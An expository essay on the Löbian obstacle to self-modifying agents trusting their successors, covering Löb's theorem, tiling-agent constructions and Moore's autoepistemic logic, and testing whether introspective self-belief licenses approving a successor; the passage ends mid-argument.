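# Whether nonmonotonic self-belief lets an agent trust its successors despite Löb's theorem

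## Why can an agent that acts only on proofs not trust a successor that reasons as it does?

The Löbian obstacle is a problem for agents that can rewrite their own programs or build other agents to continue their work. An agent that acts only when it has proved that the action serves its goal cannot, in general, prove that another agent with the same axioms and rules of proof will prove only true things. It therefore lacks the grounds to hand its goal over even to an exact copy of itself. The obstacle is named after a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, in answer to Leon Henkin's question about sentences that assert their own provability. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), written by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the theorem to self-modifying agents. In the paper,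 an agent "tiles" when it can approve a successor like itself, which can approve another, and so on.

Autoepistemic logic is an alternative to proof for modeling what a reasoner accepts. It describes an agent that knows exactly what it does and does not believe, and such an agent automatically believes that whatever it believes is true. The proof-based agent lacks this belief. Whether such a belief could justify building a successor depends on what exactly stops the proof-based agent from building one.

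### The parent, the successor and the missing step

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference whose proofs a computer program can check. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, is strong enough for everything that follows. Kurt Gödel showed how to code sentences and proofs as numbers, which lets a theory of arithmetic express facts about its own proofs. For the agent's theory T, the provability predicate □ turns a sentence φ into the arithmetic sentence □φ, which means "T proves φ". Reasoning in T is monotonic, meaning that a new axiom can add theorems but never remove one.

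In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model, a parent agent has a goal G and takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action leads to G. One action available to it is switching on a successor, which it builds to pursue the same goal. (The successor may also be the parent itself after rewriting its own code.) The successor follows the same rule, so it does an action b only if it has proved b→G, "if the successor does b, then G comes about".

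Their example is a modest one. The goal is that two registers, storage cells in a computer, hold numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12. A parent that did the algebra itself would find 2 and 6 and write them in. Suppose that it wants to leave the search to a successor instead. By inspecting the successor's program, the parent can prove two facts:

1. If the parent switches the successor on, the successor will do some action b.
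2. Whatever action b the successor does, T proves b→G.

To satisfy its own rule, the parent must prove that switching the successor on leads to G. So it supposes that it has switched the successor on. By fact 1 the successor does some b, and by fact 2 □(b→G) holds. If the parent could infer b→G from □(b→G), then G would follow, because b happens, and the proof would be complete. This inference is the only step that isn't routine. It requires an instance of the self-trust schema for proofs, which the parent lacks. The schema is the collection of all sentences of the form □φ→φ, "if φ is provable, then φ".

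If the parent could predict which b the successor will choose, it could prove b→G directly and would hardly need a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require the parent to reason about the successor's actions only in general terms, "for every b". They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

The parent cannot always pass from "T proves this sentence" to the sentence itself, even when the sentence only concerns the sum of two numbers. T proves that 5 + 5 is not 8. If T also proved "if T proves 5 + 5 = 8, then 5 + 5 = 8", then T would also prove that it does not prove 5 + 5 = 8. Since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, T would thereby prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can do that. The parent therefore cannot rule out that the successor will write 5 and 5 into the registers, with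 a formally valid proof that they meet the goal.

The parent doubts the successor because the successor uses proof as its test. If the successor instead added and multiplied the two numbers before writing them, the parent could follow the computation within T and would have no such doubt. But most goals worth delegating have no such direct test.

### Löb's theorem, line by line

Gödel's theorem rules out self-trust for sentences that T refutes. Löb's theorem applies to every sentence φ. If T proves □φ→φ ("if φ is provable, then φ"), then T proves φ. T therefore proves this implication only when φ is already a theorem, so the implication adds nothing.

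The proof turns on a self-referential sentence, which here means a sentence provably equivalent to a statement about whether that same sentence is provable. A standard construction, the diagonal lemma, supplies such a sentence for any statement of this form. Given φ, choose L so that T proves L ↔ (□L→φ). Roughly, L amounts to "if T proves this very sentence, then φ". Three conditions on □ do the rest of the work, and provability in PA or any of the stronger theories discussed here meets them all:

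- *Necessitation*: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ. A proof is a finite object, and T can verify that it is one.
- *Distribution*, which modal logicians call axiom K: T proves □(φ→ψ) → (□φ→□ψ). Joining a proof of φ→ψ to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ.
- *Axiom 4*: T proves □φ→□□φ. This is necessitation over again, now as a theorem of T.

Assume that T proves □φ→φ. Then T proves each of the following lines.

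| Line | Sentence | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □φ→φ | assumption |
| 2 | L ↔ (□L→φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 3 | L → (□L→φ) | left-to-right half of 2 |
| 4 | □(L → (□L→φ)) | necessitation on 3 |
| 5 | □L → □(□L→φ) | distribution on 4 |
| 6 | □L → (□□L→□φ) | distribution on the right side of 5 |
| 7 | □L → □□L | axiom 4 |
| 8 | □L → □φ | 6 and 7 |
| 9 | □L → φ | 8 and 1 |
| 10 | L | 9 and the right-to-left half of 2 |
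| 11 | □L | necessitation on 10 |
| 12 | φ | 9 and 11 |

The proof uses the assumption only at line 9. Lines 2 to 8 hold for any φ, so for every sentence φ, true or false, there is a sentence L such that if L is provable, so is φ. A single instance of self-trust then allows the step from "φ is provable" to φ, which is enough to prove L, and the rest of the proof follows. Substituting 0 = 1 for φ gives Gödel's result, since □(0=1)→0=1 is another way to state that T is consistent.

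The twelve-line derivation does not require □ to mean provability. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, uses much the same derivation as a template for logics of knowledge and belief, and counts the self-referential sentence as a fourth condition alongside distribution, necessitation and axiom 4. The standard logic of belief meets the other three conditions. Its version of axiom 4 is positive introspection, which says that whenever the agent believes φ, it believes that it believes φ. If such an agent can also form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem holds for its beliefs too. Ahrenbach does not think it reasonable to forbid these sentences, since people reason about them without difficulty. Replacing proof with belief therefore does not avoid the obstacle by itself, and anyone who takes that approach has to show which of the four conditions fails.

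### What the theorem does to the parent

The parent needs to prove □(b→G) → (b→G) in T for every b that the successor might choose. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only when it already proves b→G, in which case the parent doesn't need the successor's judgement.

One could add the self-trust schema to T as an axiom, since the diagonal lemma lets a theory refer to itself in its own axioms, but this makes the problem worse. T then proves b→G for every b, so a successor that uses T can justify any action, including writing 5 and 5. The parent also cannot adopt the schema provisionally and drop the harmful instances. T is monotonic, so once line 12 is a theorem, adding premises cannot remove it.

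Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found the same obstacle in an agent that weighs expected utilities instead of pursuing an all-or-nothing goal. The agent has a default action, the fallback, and a clever but not fully trusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof that the suggested action has at least the expected utility of the fallback. To approve a successor of the same design, the agent must infer that an action is at least as good as the successor's fallback from the fact that this is provable. If the agent's theory T allows this inference for its own proofs, T proves that *every* action is at least as good as the fallback, which makes the fallback the worst policy. Ordinary set theory (ZFC, the usual foundation for mathematics) does not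 allow the inference, so an agent that uses it cannot justify even an obviously safe rewrite.

The agent's refusal to trust its successor has some merit, as Fallenstein and Soares point out with the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. It can press now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with its code unchanged. If it trusts its own later reasoning, it can argue that its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will still get pressed, so waiting is fine. The same argument works at every later step, so the agent never presses. An agent that reasons in ZFC cannot complete the argument, so it presses the button. Any solution to the Löbian obstacle has to avoid this behaviour.

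An agent that reasons in T can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. From some theory T₀, we can build T₁ by adding every sentence of the form "if T₀ proves φ, then φ", build T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, which can approve one that reasons in T₅. The seventh successor reasons in T₀, and the sequence has no weaker theory for its own successor to use. Starting with an infinite index does not help much. An agent that reasons in T_ω, a theory that includes all the finite stages, can approve a successor at any one of them, but only finitely many stages remain below that successor. The chain also ends from any higher starting point, because every descending sequence of ordinals (the numbers that continue counting past the finite ones) is finite.

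Each step down the ladder also reduces mathematical ability. Goodstein's theorem is that certain sequences of numbers, which grow enormously at first, always return to 0. PA proves this for each particular starting number but not for all of them at once. PA plus the assumption that PA's theorems are true proves the general statement. A line of agents that descends the ladder to become more capable therefore loses theorems of this sort at every rewrite.

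### Four requirements for a solution

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ask four things of a solution. One, *indefinitely tiling trust*, addresses the ladder by requiring that the line of successors be able to continue forever without any member's theory falling below some fixed level of strength. The mathematician Nik Weaver illustrates the other three in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013), mostly with examples adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

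*Naturalistic trust* is trust in a reasoner that the agent encounters in its environment. Suppose an agent builds an assistant whose only job is to prove theorems in T and report when it has proved a sentence φ on which the agent would act. The agent learns from the report that φ is provable, but by Löb's theorem it cannot in general infer φ from this. It has to check the proof line by line, even though it already knows the proof will pass. *Reflective trust* is the agent's trust in its own reasoning. The proof of φ may be astronomically long even when there is a short proof that it exists. The agent then knows that it could prove φ but still cannot act on it.

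Weaver notes that a crude repair handles both cases by letting a proof of □φ license any action that a proof of φ would license. The repair fails on slightly more complicated sentences. If the agent has proved "φ or □φ", a proof of either alternative would license it to act, but it has proved neither, so it cannot act.

*Coherent quantified belief* requires that if the agent can prove "for every n, T proves φ(n)", it can also prove "for every n, φ(n)". Taken literally, no consistent theory of the relevant kind can meet this requirement, as Weaver shows with a short argument. Let φ(n) be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in T". The following reasoning can be carried out in T for any n. If n encodes no such proof, a finite check establishes this, so T proves φ(n). If n does encode one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(n). So T proves "for every n, T proves φ(n)". By the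 requirement, T would then also prove "for every n, φ(n)", which means that T is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem a consistent T cannot prove that.

We must weaken the demand, because nothing can satisfy it as it stands. The natural way is to require that the agent be able to *act* on "for every n, T proves φ(n)" as it would on "for every n, φ(n)", even if it can't prove the second statement.

### Workarounds that keep to monotonic proof

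Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that tile indefinitely. The first uses an infinite sequence of theories U₀, U₁, U₂, ..., in which each theory has axioms for the soundness of the next. Without further conditions, U₀ is inconsistent. One can show in U₀ that any proof in U₀ becomes a proof in U₁ if all the indices are raised by one, so U₀ can use its axioms about U₁ to prove its own proofs sound, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore weaken the axioms of Uₙ to state that the next theory is sound if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. A mechanical check confirms this condition for each single n. But the condition for all n together amounts to the consistency of ZFC, which these theories cannot prove, so the argument that raises the indices no longer works.

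The row never ends and no theory in it is weaker than PA. But its theories are consistent and unsound, as Fallenstein notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*. They prove that some number encodes a contradiction in ZFC, which is a strange belief for a reliable agent. Choosing a better condition would not fix this. Yudkowsky, in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong: if each theory in an infinite series extending PA proves the soundness of the next, then all of them have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus further "numbers" larger than all of these, so the theories cannot all be true of the ordinary numbers. The button story gives the intuition, since an endless line of agents, each sure that a later one will press, can be right only if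 the pressing happens at a "time" that no ordinary count reaches.

Fallenstein recovers soundness with a version in which each theory proves only that the next is *consistent*, under the same sort of condition. Consistency is enough for trust in sentences of the form "for every n, such-and-such holds of n", where a finite computation settles each case. A consistent theory proves no false sentence of this kind, because PA could verify a counterexample and a theory that had proved the sentence would then contradict itself. "Do not destroy the world" can take this form, provided that the world is computable, and so can the register goal with a fixed deadline, but "Press the button at some time" cannot. Within that limit, this seems the most solid of the monotonic results. Fallenstein and Soares extend it to agents that maximise a computable, discounted sum of future rewards, although they still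 describe a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

The other 2013 construction, parametric polymorphism, lets parent and successor use the same theory. Its language has an extra symbol κ for a number that the theory leaves almost entirely unspecified. The new axioms replace □φ→φ with a weaker version, which says that if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves φ, then φ holds with κ−1 in place of κ. When the successor proves an action safe for κ steps, the parent may conclude that it is safe for κ−1 steps. Reasoning outside the theory, one can show that the axioms remain true when κ stands for any ordinary number, so the chain can run for as many steps as one likes. But the agent itself cannot prove that κ is greater than 0, and if κ is 0, the new axioms give no guarantee. It is also hard to say what κ would mean to an agent that took the theory to be true.

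Weaver keeps □ unchanged and adds a second predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. Whatever holds is assertible, and assertibility carries through implications and "for every" statements. The converse, "if φ is assertible, then φ", is not an axiom, and the logic drops the law of excluded middle for sentences that contain the new predicate. Under these rules, the liar-like sentence "this sentence is not assertible" can be refuted without producing a contradiction. The enlarged system can then prove, in a single sentence, that all its own theorems are assertible, because the axioms are assertible and each inference from assertible lines gives another assertible line.

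To use this, the agent needs a new rule under which "φ is assertible" licenses any action that φ licenses. The rule handles the cases of the assistant, the astronomically long proof, the sentence "φ or □φ" and the weakened demand about quantified statements. A successor that acts on its own is harder, because the parent must approve in advance every judgement the successor might make. Weaver has the parent prove that its action makes it assertible that it is assertible that … G comes about, with κ₁ repetitions. The successor needs κ₂ repetitions, its own successor κ₃, and each κ is one greater than the next. No ordinary numbers can satisfy all of these equations, since a non-negative whole number cannot decrease by one forever. The equations are consistent only because any finite set of them has a solution, and Weaver admits that the device is nonstandard. Even if we accept it, no agent in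 the sequence proves that G will come about. The agents can move from "assertible" to action only because their designers gave them a rule that allows it, and the designers must justify that rule by their own reasoning.

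## What does an agent believe if it knows exactly what it does and does not believe?

Robert Moore, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, presented autoepistemic logic in *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic* (1985), which he also included in the project report *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (1985).

### The man with no older brother

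Moore asks why he believes that he has no older brother. He believes that if he had one, he would know about it. He knows of none, so he concludes that he has none. His reason is not that a parent told him so, and he did not infer it by sifting through evidence.

Moore contrasts the argument about an older brother with a guess. If he believed that most MIT graduates are eldest sons, he could infer that he is probably an eldest son, since he is an MIT graduate. Both premises could be true and the conclusion still false. Moore calls this default reasoning. In the argument about an older brother, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If he turned out to have an older brother, his premise that he would know of one would be false. Moore calls this autoepistemic reasoning because one of the premises is about the reasoner's own beliefs.

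Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński later defended the distinction in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*, showing that a default and its autoepistemic counterpart can differ in truth. For example, the default "most birds can fly" has roughly the counterpart "every bird can fly unless I have information that it can't". If 95% of birds can fly but the agent has never heard of one of the flightless ones, the default is true and the counterpart is false. If hardly any birds can fly but the agent has a list of all those that can't, the default is false and the counterpart is true.

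Both kinds of reasoning are nonmonotonic, meaning that a new premise can remove an earlier conclusion. A default conclusion may have to be withdrawn because it was tentative from the start. Moore would have to withdraw his conclusion about his brother because the sentence "I know of no older brother" was true of him before the news and is false of him after it. He compares such sentences to "I am hungry", whose truth depends on who says it and when.

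Here Bφ means "I believe φ" (Moore writes L for B). B refers to whatever the agent currently believes, so the meaning of Bφ changes when those beliefs change. The meaning of the provability predicate □ does not change in this way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* points out, provability in a fixed theory of arithmetic has a single, unproblematic meaning. Adding an axiom to PA produces a new theory, but □ still refers to proofs in the old one, so statements about proofs in the new theory need a new predicate.

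### Stable sets

Moore starts with propositional logic, in which letters such as p and q stand for whole statements and combine through "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". He adds B, which can go in front of any formula, including one that already contains B. He leaves out "for every" and "there is" because it is unclear what they mean when they stand outside B and bind a variable inside it. Whether p is true depends on the world, while Bp is true exactly when p is among the agent's beliefs.

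The logic concerns belief and would not work for knowledge, because someone who falsely believes p thinks he knows p and is unaware that he doesn't. Introspection can at best tell an agent whether it believes p, not whether p is true.

Let T now stand for the complete set of an agent's beliefs. (In the discussion of proofs, T was a theory with axioms.) The philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested, in a note of 1980 from which Moore takes the idea, that the beliefs of an ideally rational agent should meet three conditions:

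- *Logical closure*: T contains every logical consequence of its members.
- *Positive introspection*: if φ is in T, so is Bφ.
- *Negative introspection*: if φ is not in T, then ¬Bφ is in T.

A set T that meets these conditions is called stable because an ideally rational agent with these beliefs has no further conclusions to draw. If T is also consistent, the agent's beliefs about its own beliefs are exactly right. If Bφ is in T, then φ must be too, since otherwise negative introspection would add ¬Bφ and make T inconsistent. Similarly, if ¬Bφ is in T, then φ is not.

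Suppose an agent's beliefs about the world are just q and its logical consequences. The stable set then contains Bq, because q is in it, and both ¬Bp and ¬B¬p, because the agent has no opinion about p. It also contains BBq, B¬Bp and so on. Moore proves that two stable sets with the same B-free formulas are identical, so an ideally introspective agent's beliefs about the world determine everything it believes about its own beliefs. Moore presents the infinite stable set as an ideal on which rational agents should converge as their time and memory grow.

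Stability does not ensure that the agent has reasons for its beliefs. In a 1992 paper on introspective belief, Kurt Konolige describes an agent whose only premise is "p or q". One stable set that contains this premise also contains p. An agent with those beliefs knows exactly what it does and does not believe, but nothing in the premise supports p.

### Expansions

To exclude such beliefs, Moore requires that everything in T follow from the premises together with the truth about what T contains. If A is the set of premises and Cn(X) stands for all the logical consequences of X, then T is an expansion of A when

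T = Cn(A ∪ {Bφ : φ in T} ∪ {¬Bφ : φ not in T}).

Because T appears on both sides, the equation can be used to check a proposed set T but not to compute one directly. To check T, one adds to the premises a true report of what T does and does not contain, then draws all the logical consequences. If the result is T again, T is an expansion. Moore shows that a stable set containing the premises A is an expansion exactly when the truth of the premises guarantees that all the agent's beliefs are true.

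The older brother example has one expansion. Let p be "I have an older brother", and let the only premise be p→Bp, "if I have an older brother, I believe that I do". We need to check two possibilities, that the agent believes p and that it does not.

- Suppose that p is in T. The report on T then includes Bp. But p does not follow from Bp and p→Bp, since both would be true of someone who believed in a brother who did not exist. This T fails the test.
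- Suppose that p is not in T. The report then includes ¬Bp, which together with the premise yields ¬p. The agent believes that it has no older brother, p stays out of T as supposed, and T passes.

So the agent has a single expansion, and it contains ¬p. If we add p as a second premise, the only expansion contains p and Bp but not ¬p. The extra premise has removed a conclusion, although every step within each expansion is ordinary logic.

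Gelfond, in *On Stratified Autoepistemic Theories* (1987), works through a similar case in which the premise ¬Bp→q leads the agent to believe q. Wiktor Marek showed that any consistent premises without B have exactly one expansion. Gelfond extends this result to premises that can be sorted into layers, so that a premise refers to belief in a statement only after lower layers have settled that statement.

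Other premises allow more than one expansion. Moore's example is the pair ¬Bp→q and ¬Bq→p, "if I don't believe p, then q" and "if I don't believe q, then p". An agent that believes neither p nor q would have to infer both. An agent that believes both has no support for either, since each conditional yields its conclusion only when the agent lacks the other belief. In one of the two remaining expansions, the agent believes q because it does not believe p, and in the other it believes p because it does not believe q. Both are fully rational by Moore's standard, and the premises give no reason to prefer one. An outside observer who knows only the premises can be sure that the agent believes "p or q", but cannot tell which of the two it believes.

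There may also be no expansion, which leaves the agent with no acceptable set of beliefs. This happens with the single premise ¬Bp→p, "if I don't believe p, then p". If p is not in T, then ¬Bp is, and p follows, so p is in T after all. If p is in T, the report contains Bp, which makes the premise true whether or not p is. Nothing then supports p, so T fails the test. Some stable sets contain the premise, but they all contain p too, and no argument from the premise establishes p.

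The definition of an expansion allows a belief to support itself through the report on T. If A contains Bp→p, an agent that believes p has Bp in its report and can derive p from it. Stricter kinds of expansion exclude this circularity.

### The agent believes that its beliefs are true

For an agent that wants to trust its own reasoning, the important result is that every stable set contains the whole self-trust schema. Whatever φ may be, the agent believes Bφ→φ, "if I believe φ, then φ". Moore states the result almost in passing, and the proof needs only two cases:

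1. If φ is in T, then Bφ→φ is in T by logical closure, because a conditional follows from its own conclusion.
2. If φ is not in T, then ¬Bφ is in T by negative introspection. Bφ→φ follows from ¬Bφ, because a conditional is true whenever its condition is false.

When the agent believes φ, it accepts the conditional "if I believe φ, then φ" because it already accepts φ. When it doesn't believe φ, it accepts the conditional because it knows that the condition is false. It doesn't examine whether its beliefs are reliable in either case.

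Moore (1984), in *Possible-World Semantics For Autoepistemic Logic*, described these agents in a second way that makes the result more intuitive. We can represent a stable set by a collection of possible worlds, which are the ways things might be for all the agent believes. The agent believes φ when φ is true in every world in the collection, and Bφ is true in each of these worlds under the same condition. So if Bφ is true in one of the worlds, φ is true in all of them, including that one. Bφ→φ is therefore true throughout the collection, and the agent believes it. But if the agent has a false belief, the actual world is not in the collection, and the conditional can fail there.

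The agent therefore always believes the schema, but the schema isn't always true. If the agent believes φ and φ is false, then Bφ→φ is false too, but the agent still believes Bφ→φ. Konolige separates the schema from the other principles of belief for this reason. Every stable set is closed under logic and open to introspection, whatever the world is like. But whether Bφ→φ is true depends on how the agent's beliefs relate to the world, which introspection can't verify. The strongest guarantee is that if all the premises of an expansion are true, then all the beliefs in it are true, and so is every instance of the schema.

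The schema also consists of separate conditionals, one for each φ. Because Moore's language has no "for every", the agent cannot combine them into the single belief "everything I believe is true".

The schema follows from the agent's other beliefs, so it cannot give the agent any new belief about the world. Moore warns against making it a premise, writing that "an agent who assumes that he is infallible is liable to believe anything", since Bφ→φ could then serve as a reason for believing φ.

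Some philosophers would object that a rational agent should not have this kind of confidence, even as a consequence. Moore's project report describes work by his colleague David Israel, who appeals to the paradox of the preface. An author who stands by each statement in a book may still apologise in the preface for the errors that surely remain. It seems irrational to believe that one is not mistaken about anything, so Israel rejects the principle that we believe "if I believe φ, then φ". He proposes replacing full introspection with the weaker requirement that an agent which believes φ should not believe that it doesn't believe φ. This rules out one kind of false belief about oneself without requiring the agent to know everything it does not believe, and case 2 of the proof then fails.

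The objection counts against stable sets as a model of human belief. An agent with a consistent stable set believes the conjunction of any finite list of its beliefs, so it cannot believe that the list contains a mistake or honestly say so in a preface. Whether this matters in an artificial agent depends on how good its premises are, because the agent cannot express a general doubt about them in this logic.

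### Belief and provability compared

So the agent with a stable set has the schema for B that the proof-based agent lacks for □. The table compares B and □ one principle at a time to show where they differ. It assumes that the stable set is consistent and that □ means provability in PA. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction.

| Principle, written for B | Does a stable set contain it? | Does PA prove it for □? |
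|---|---|---|
| Distribution: B(φ→ψ) → (Bφ→Bψ) | always | always |
| Positive introspection: Bφ→BBφ | always | always |
| Negative introspection: ¬Bφ→B¬Bφ | always | only if PA proves φ |
| Consistency: ¬B⊥ | yes | no |
| Self-trust: Bφ→φ | always | only if PA proves φ |
| Löb's principle: B(Bφ→φ)→Bφ | only if the agent believes φ | always |

The middle column follows from the definition of a stable set. The right-hand column follows from known results about GL, the standard logic of provability, whose distinctive axiom is Löb's principle (Löb's theorem as a single formula). Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence of arithmetic obtained by replacing the formula's letters with particular sentences, a theorem stated in Arbital's *Provability logic*. GL's theorems are therefore exactly the general principles about □, expressed in this language,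 that PA can prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that positive introspection, a separate condition on stable sets, can be derived in GL from Löb's principle and distribution.

B and □ agree on distribution and positive introspection and differ on everything else. Negative introspection is the source of the difference in self-trust. This becomes clear if we rewrite the two-case proof as a derivation about belief, so that its last line reads "the agent believes Bφ→φ":

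| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bφ → B(Bφ→φ) | φ implies Bφ→φ; distribution |
| 2 | B¬Bφ → B(Bφ→φ) | ¬Bφ implies Bφ→φ; distribution |
| 3 | ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | negative introspection |
| 4 | ¬Bφ → B(Bφ→φ) | 3 and 2 |
| 5 | B(Bφ→φ) | 1 and 4, since either Bφ or ¬Bφ |

With □ in place of B, PA still proves lines 1 and 2, but the proof-based agent's derivation fails at line 3. Although PA can prove that each of its theorems is provable, there is no sentence that PA can prove to be unprovable. As with 5 + 5 = 8, such a proof would let PA prove its own consistency, which it cannot do.

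An agent with a stable set does not believe ⊥, so by negative introspection it believes that it does not believe ⊥. In that sense, it believes in its own consistency. If provability in PA (□) satisfied negative introspection, a consistent PA would have to prove its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Provability Logic* expresses the theorem with the formula ¬□⊥ ↔ ¬□¬□⊥.

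Self-trust depends on an agent knowing what it does *not* believe, and knowing what it does believe contributes nothing. Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle proposed a nonmonotonic logic before Moore did. Moore describes its agents as knowing everything about what they do not believe, though they may know nothing about what they do believe. In his terms, the logic has negative introspection without positive introspection. The two-case proof uses only logical closure and negative introspection, so these agents also have the self-trust schema. PA, which has positive but not negative introspection, lacks the schema.

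Löb's principle then has to fail for B. Suppose the agent does not believe φ. It still believes Bφ→φ, so by positive introspection it believes B(Bφ→φ), and by negative introspection it believes ¬Bφ. These two beliefs contradict Löb's principle for φ. An agent with a consistent stable set can therefore believe "if I believed φ, φ would be true" without believing φ. If a proof-based agent proves the corresponding statement, by Löb's theorem it can also prove φ.

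The derivation of Löb's theorem required four conditions, and stable sets meet three of them: distribution, positive introspection and necessitation, which here means that the agent believes Bφ whenever it believes φ. They lack the fourth, a self-referential sentence. In Moore's language, B applies only to a complete formula, so every formula is longer than any formula to which it applies B, and none can contain a statement about itself. PA allows self-reference because □ applies to the code numbers of sentences, and a sentence can refer to its own code number. Moore mentions in a note that a belief predicate, which would also apply to names of sentences, might allow a sentence that amounts to "I believe this very sentence". The agent's beliefs about the world would then no longer determine whether it believes that sentence.

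## Does this self-belief license trust in a successor?

In the register example, the parent's proof stopped at the step from "T proves b→G" to b→G. An agent with a stable set seems to have what this step requires, because it believes Bφ→φ for every φ. It either believes φ or knows that it does not believe φ, and Bφ→φ follows in both cases. Suppose a parent and its successor share all their beliefs, and the successor acts on belief instead of proof. The parent could then try to argue that whatever the successor believes about its action is true, so switching it on will achieve the goal.

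Nobody appears to have published this argument as a way past the Löbian obstacle in either Moore's logic or Raymond Reiter's related system, default logic, though a few works come close.

### Neighbouring proposals

The nearest work is by Ahrenbach, who avoids Löb's theorem by giving up positive introspection. Instead, he requires that if an agent believes φ, it does not believe that it fails to know φ. A second, weaker logic requires only that the agent does not *know* that it fails to know φ. He also omits negative introspection, because it would restore positive introspection.

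But the stable set got its self-trust from negative introspection. An agent that obeys Ahrenbach's axioms can consider it possible that φ is true and it believes φ, and also possible that φ is false and it believes φ anyway. Such an agent does not believe Bφ→φ. Ahrenbach welcomes this modesty, since he thinks a realistic agent should not take all its beliefs for knowledge. As a result, though, his logics give an agent no general reason to trust a copy of itself, and he does not apply them to an agent that builds one.

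*Escaping the Loebian Obstacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that an agent believe its logic L is sound, but hold that belief outside L. The belief would cover proofs in L from any source, so the agent could delegate proofs to subordinates with more computing power. A commenter replied that this only creates a new system, L′, which trusts L but not itself. The reply seems right. If the outside belief affects what the agent does, the agent decides by L′, and so does a successor of the same design. The proposal therefore only adds another theory to the ladder of theories.

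Two other works use some of the same ideas. *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic* assigns probabilities or probability intervals to mathematical sentences. *Self-reference and incompleteness in a non-monotonic setting* concerns counterparts of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem for nonmonotonic reasoning.

The argument from self-belief therefore has to be built directly from Moore's definitions. Two actions are enough to show where the argument fails and what is needed to repair it.

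### An action that nobody has tested

Suppose that the successor has two options for filling the registers. Action a is to write 2 and 6. Action b is to copy in two numbers from an old file that neither agent has read. The letters a and b will also stand for the statements "the successor does a" and "the successor does b". Because the two agents have the same beliefs, one operator B serves for both. Once the parent supposes that it has switched the successor on, it has four premises:

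1. a→G. (Writing 2 and 6 meets the goal.)
2. a∨b. (The successor does at least one of the two.)
3. a→B(a→G). (It does a only if it believes that doing a leads to G.)
4. b→B(b→G). (It does b only if it believes that doing b leads to G.)

The parent knows nothing about the file, so we might expect it not to believe b→G. Suppose that it doesn't. Then by negative introspection it believes ¬B(b→G), and by premise 4 it infers ¬b, which means that the successor will leave the file alone. But a conditional is true whenever its condition is false, so the parent can infer b→G from ¬b and therefore believes it, which contradicts the supposition.

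Suppose instead that it does believe b→G. The report on its beliefs then contains B(b→G), which makes premises 3 and 4 true whatever the successor does, so premise 4 no longer excludes b. The remaining premises, a→G and a∨b, would both be true even if the successor copied two wrong numbers from the file. So b→G does not follow, and this belief set fails the test for an expansion.

These are the only two possibilities, so the premises have no expansion. The parent therefore has no acceptable set of beliefs and cannot approve even a successor that would have written 2 and 6. The cause is Moore's troublesome premise ¬Bp→p, with b→G in place of p. This premise already follows from the successor's rule of acting only on what it believes will work.

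A proof-based parent can derive the corresponding implication, "if b→G is not provable, then b→G". This is harmless because that parent can never prove that a sentence is unprovable. The introspective parent, however, knows which sentences it does not believe. This knowledge gives it self-trust, but also leads it to infer b→G from the fact that it does not believe b→G.

Every stable set contains the self-trust schema, but that is no help to a parent whose premises have no expansion. We can try to restore one by making self-trust a fifth premise, B(b→G)→(b→G). The parent can then argue by cases:

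| Case | What follows | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The parent believes b→G | b→G | premise 5 |
| The parent does not believe b→G | ¬b, and therefore b→G | premise 4 |

One of the two cases must hold, so b→G follows by ordinary logic. There is now exactly one expansion. It contains a→G, b→G and a∨b, so it also contains G. The parent approves the successor, and the successor's rule allows it to copy the numbers from the file, although nothing in the argument concerns the file's contents.

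If the successor copies the numbers and they are wrong, premise 5 is false, so Moore's guarantee that true premises lead only to true beliefs does not apply.

Konolige gives an everyday example with the same structure. An agent believes that the office copier is broken. It also believes that if it does not know that the repairman has arrived, the copier is fine. It can infer that it must believe the repairman has arrived, but it has no grounds for that belief, so it has no expansion. If we add the premise "if I believe that he has arrived, then he has", the agent concludes that he has arrived. Konolige treats this premise as comparable to the assumption about the copier, but grants that a designer might not want an agent to reason this way. There is even more reason to avoid such reasoning when the conclusion licenses an action.

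He also describes a stricter kind of expansion, called strongly grounded, in which an agent cannot derive p by combining "if I believe p, then p" with "if I don't believe p, then p". This blocks the approval of b, but it also removes the only expansion, so the parent again cannot approve anything.

### Asking whether the action would work

The trouble comes from reading "b leads to G" as the conditional b→G, which is true if the successor simply never does b. Someone who asks whether copying from the file would work wants to know about the numbers in it, and "we aren't going to copy them" is no answer. So let W(b) be a separate statement, "b would achieve the goal", whose truth does not depend on whether anyone does b, and let W(a) be the same for a. The premises become:

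1. W(a).
2. a∨b.
3. a→BW(a) and b→BW(b). (The successor does an action only if it believes that the action would work.)
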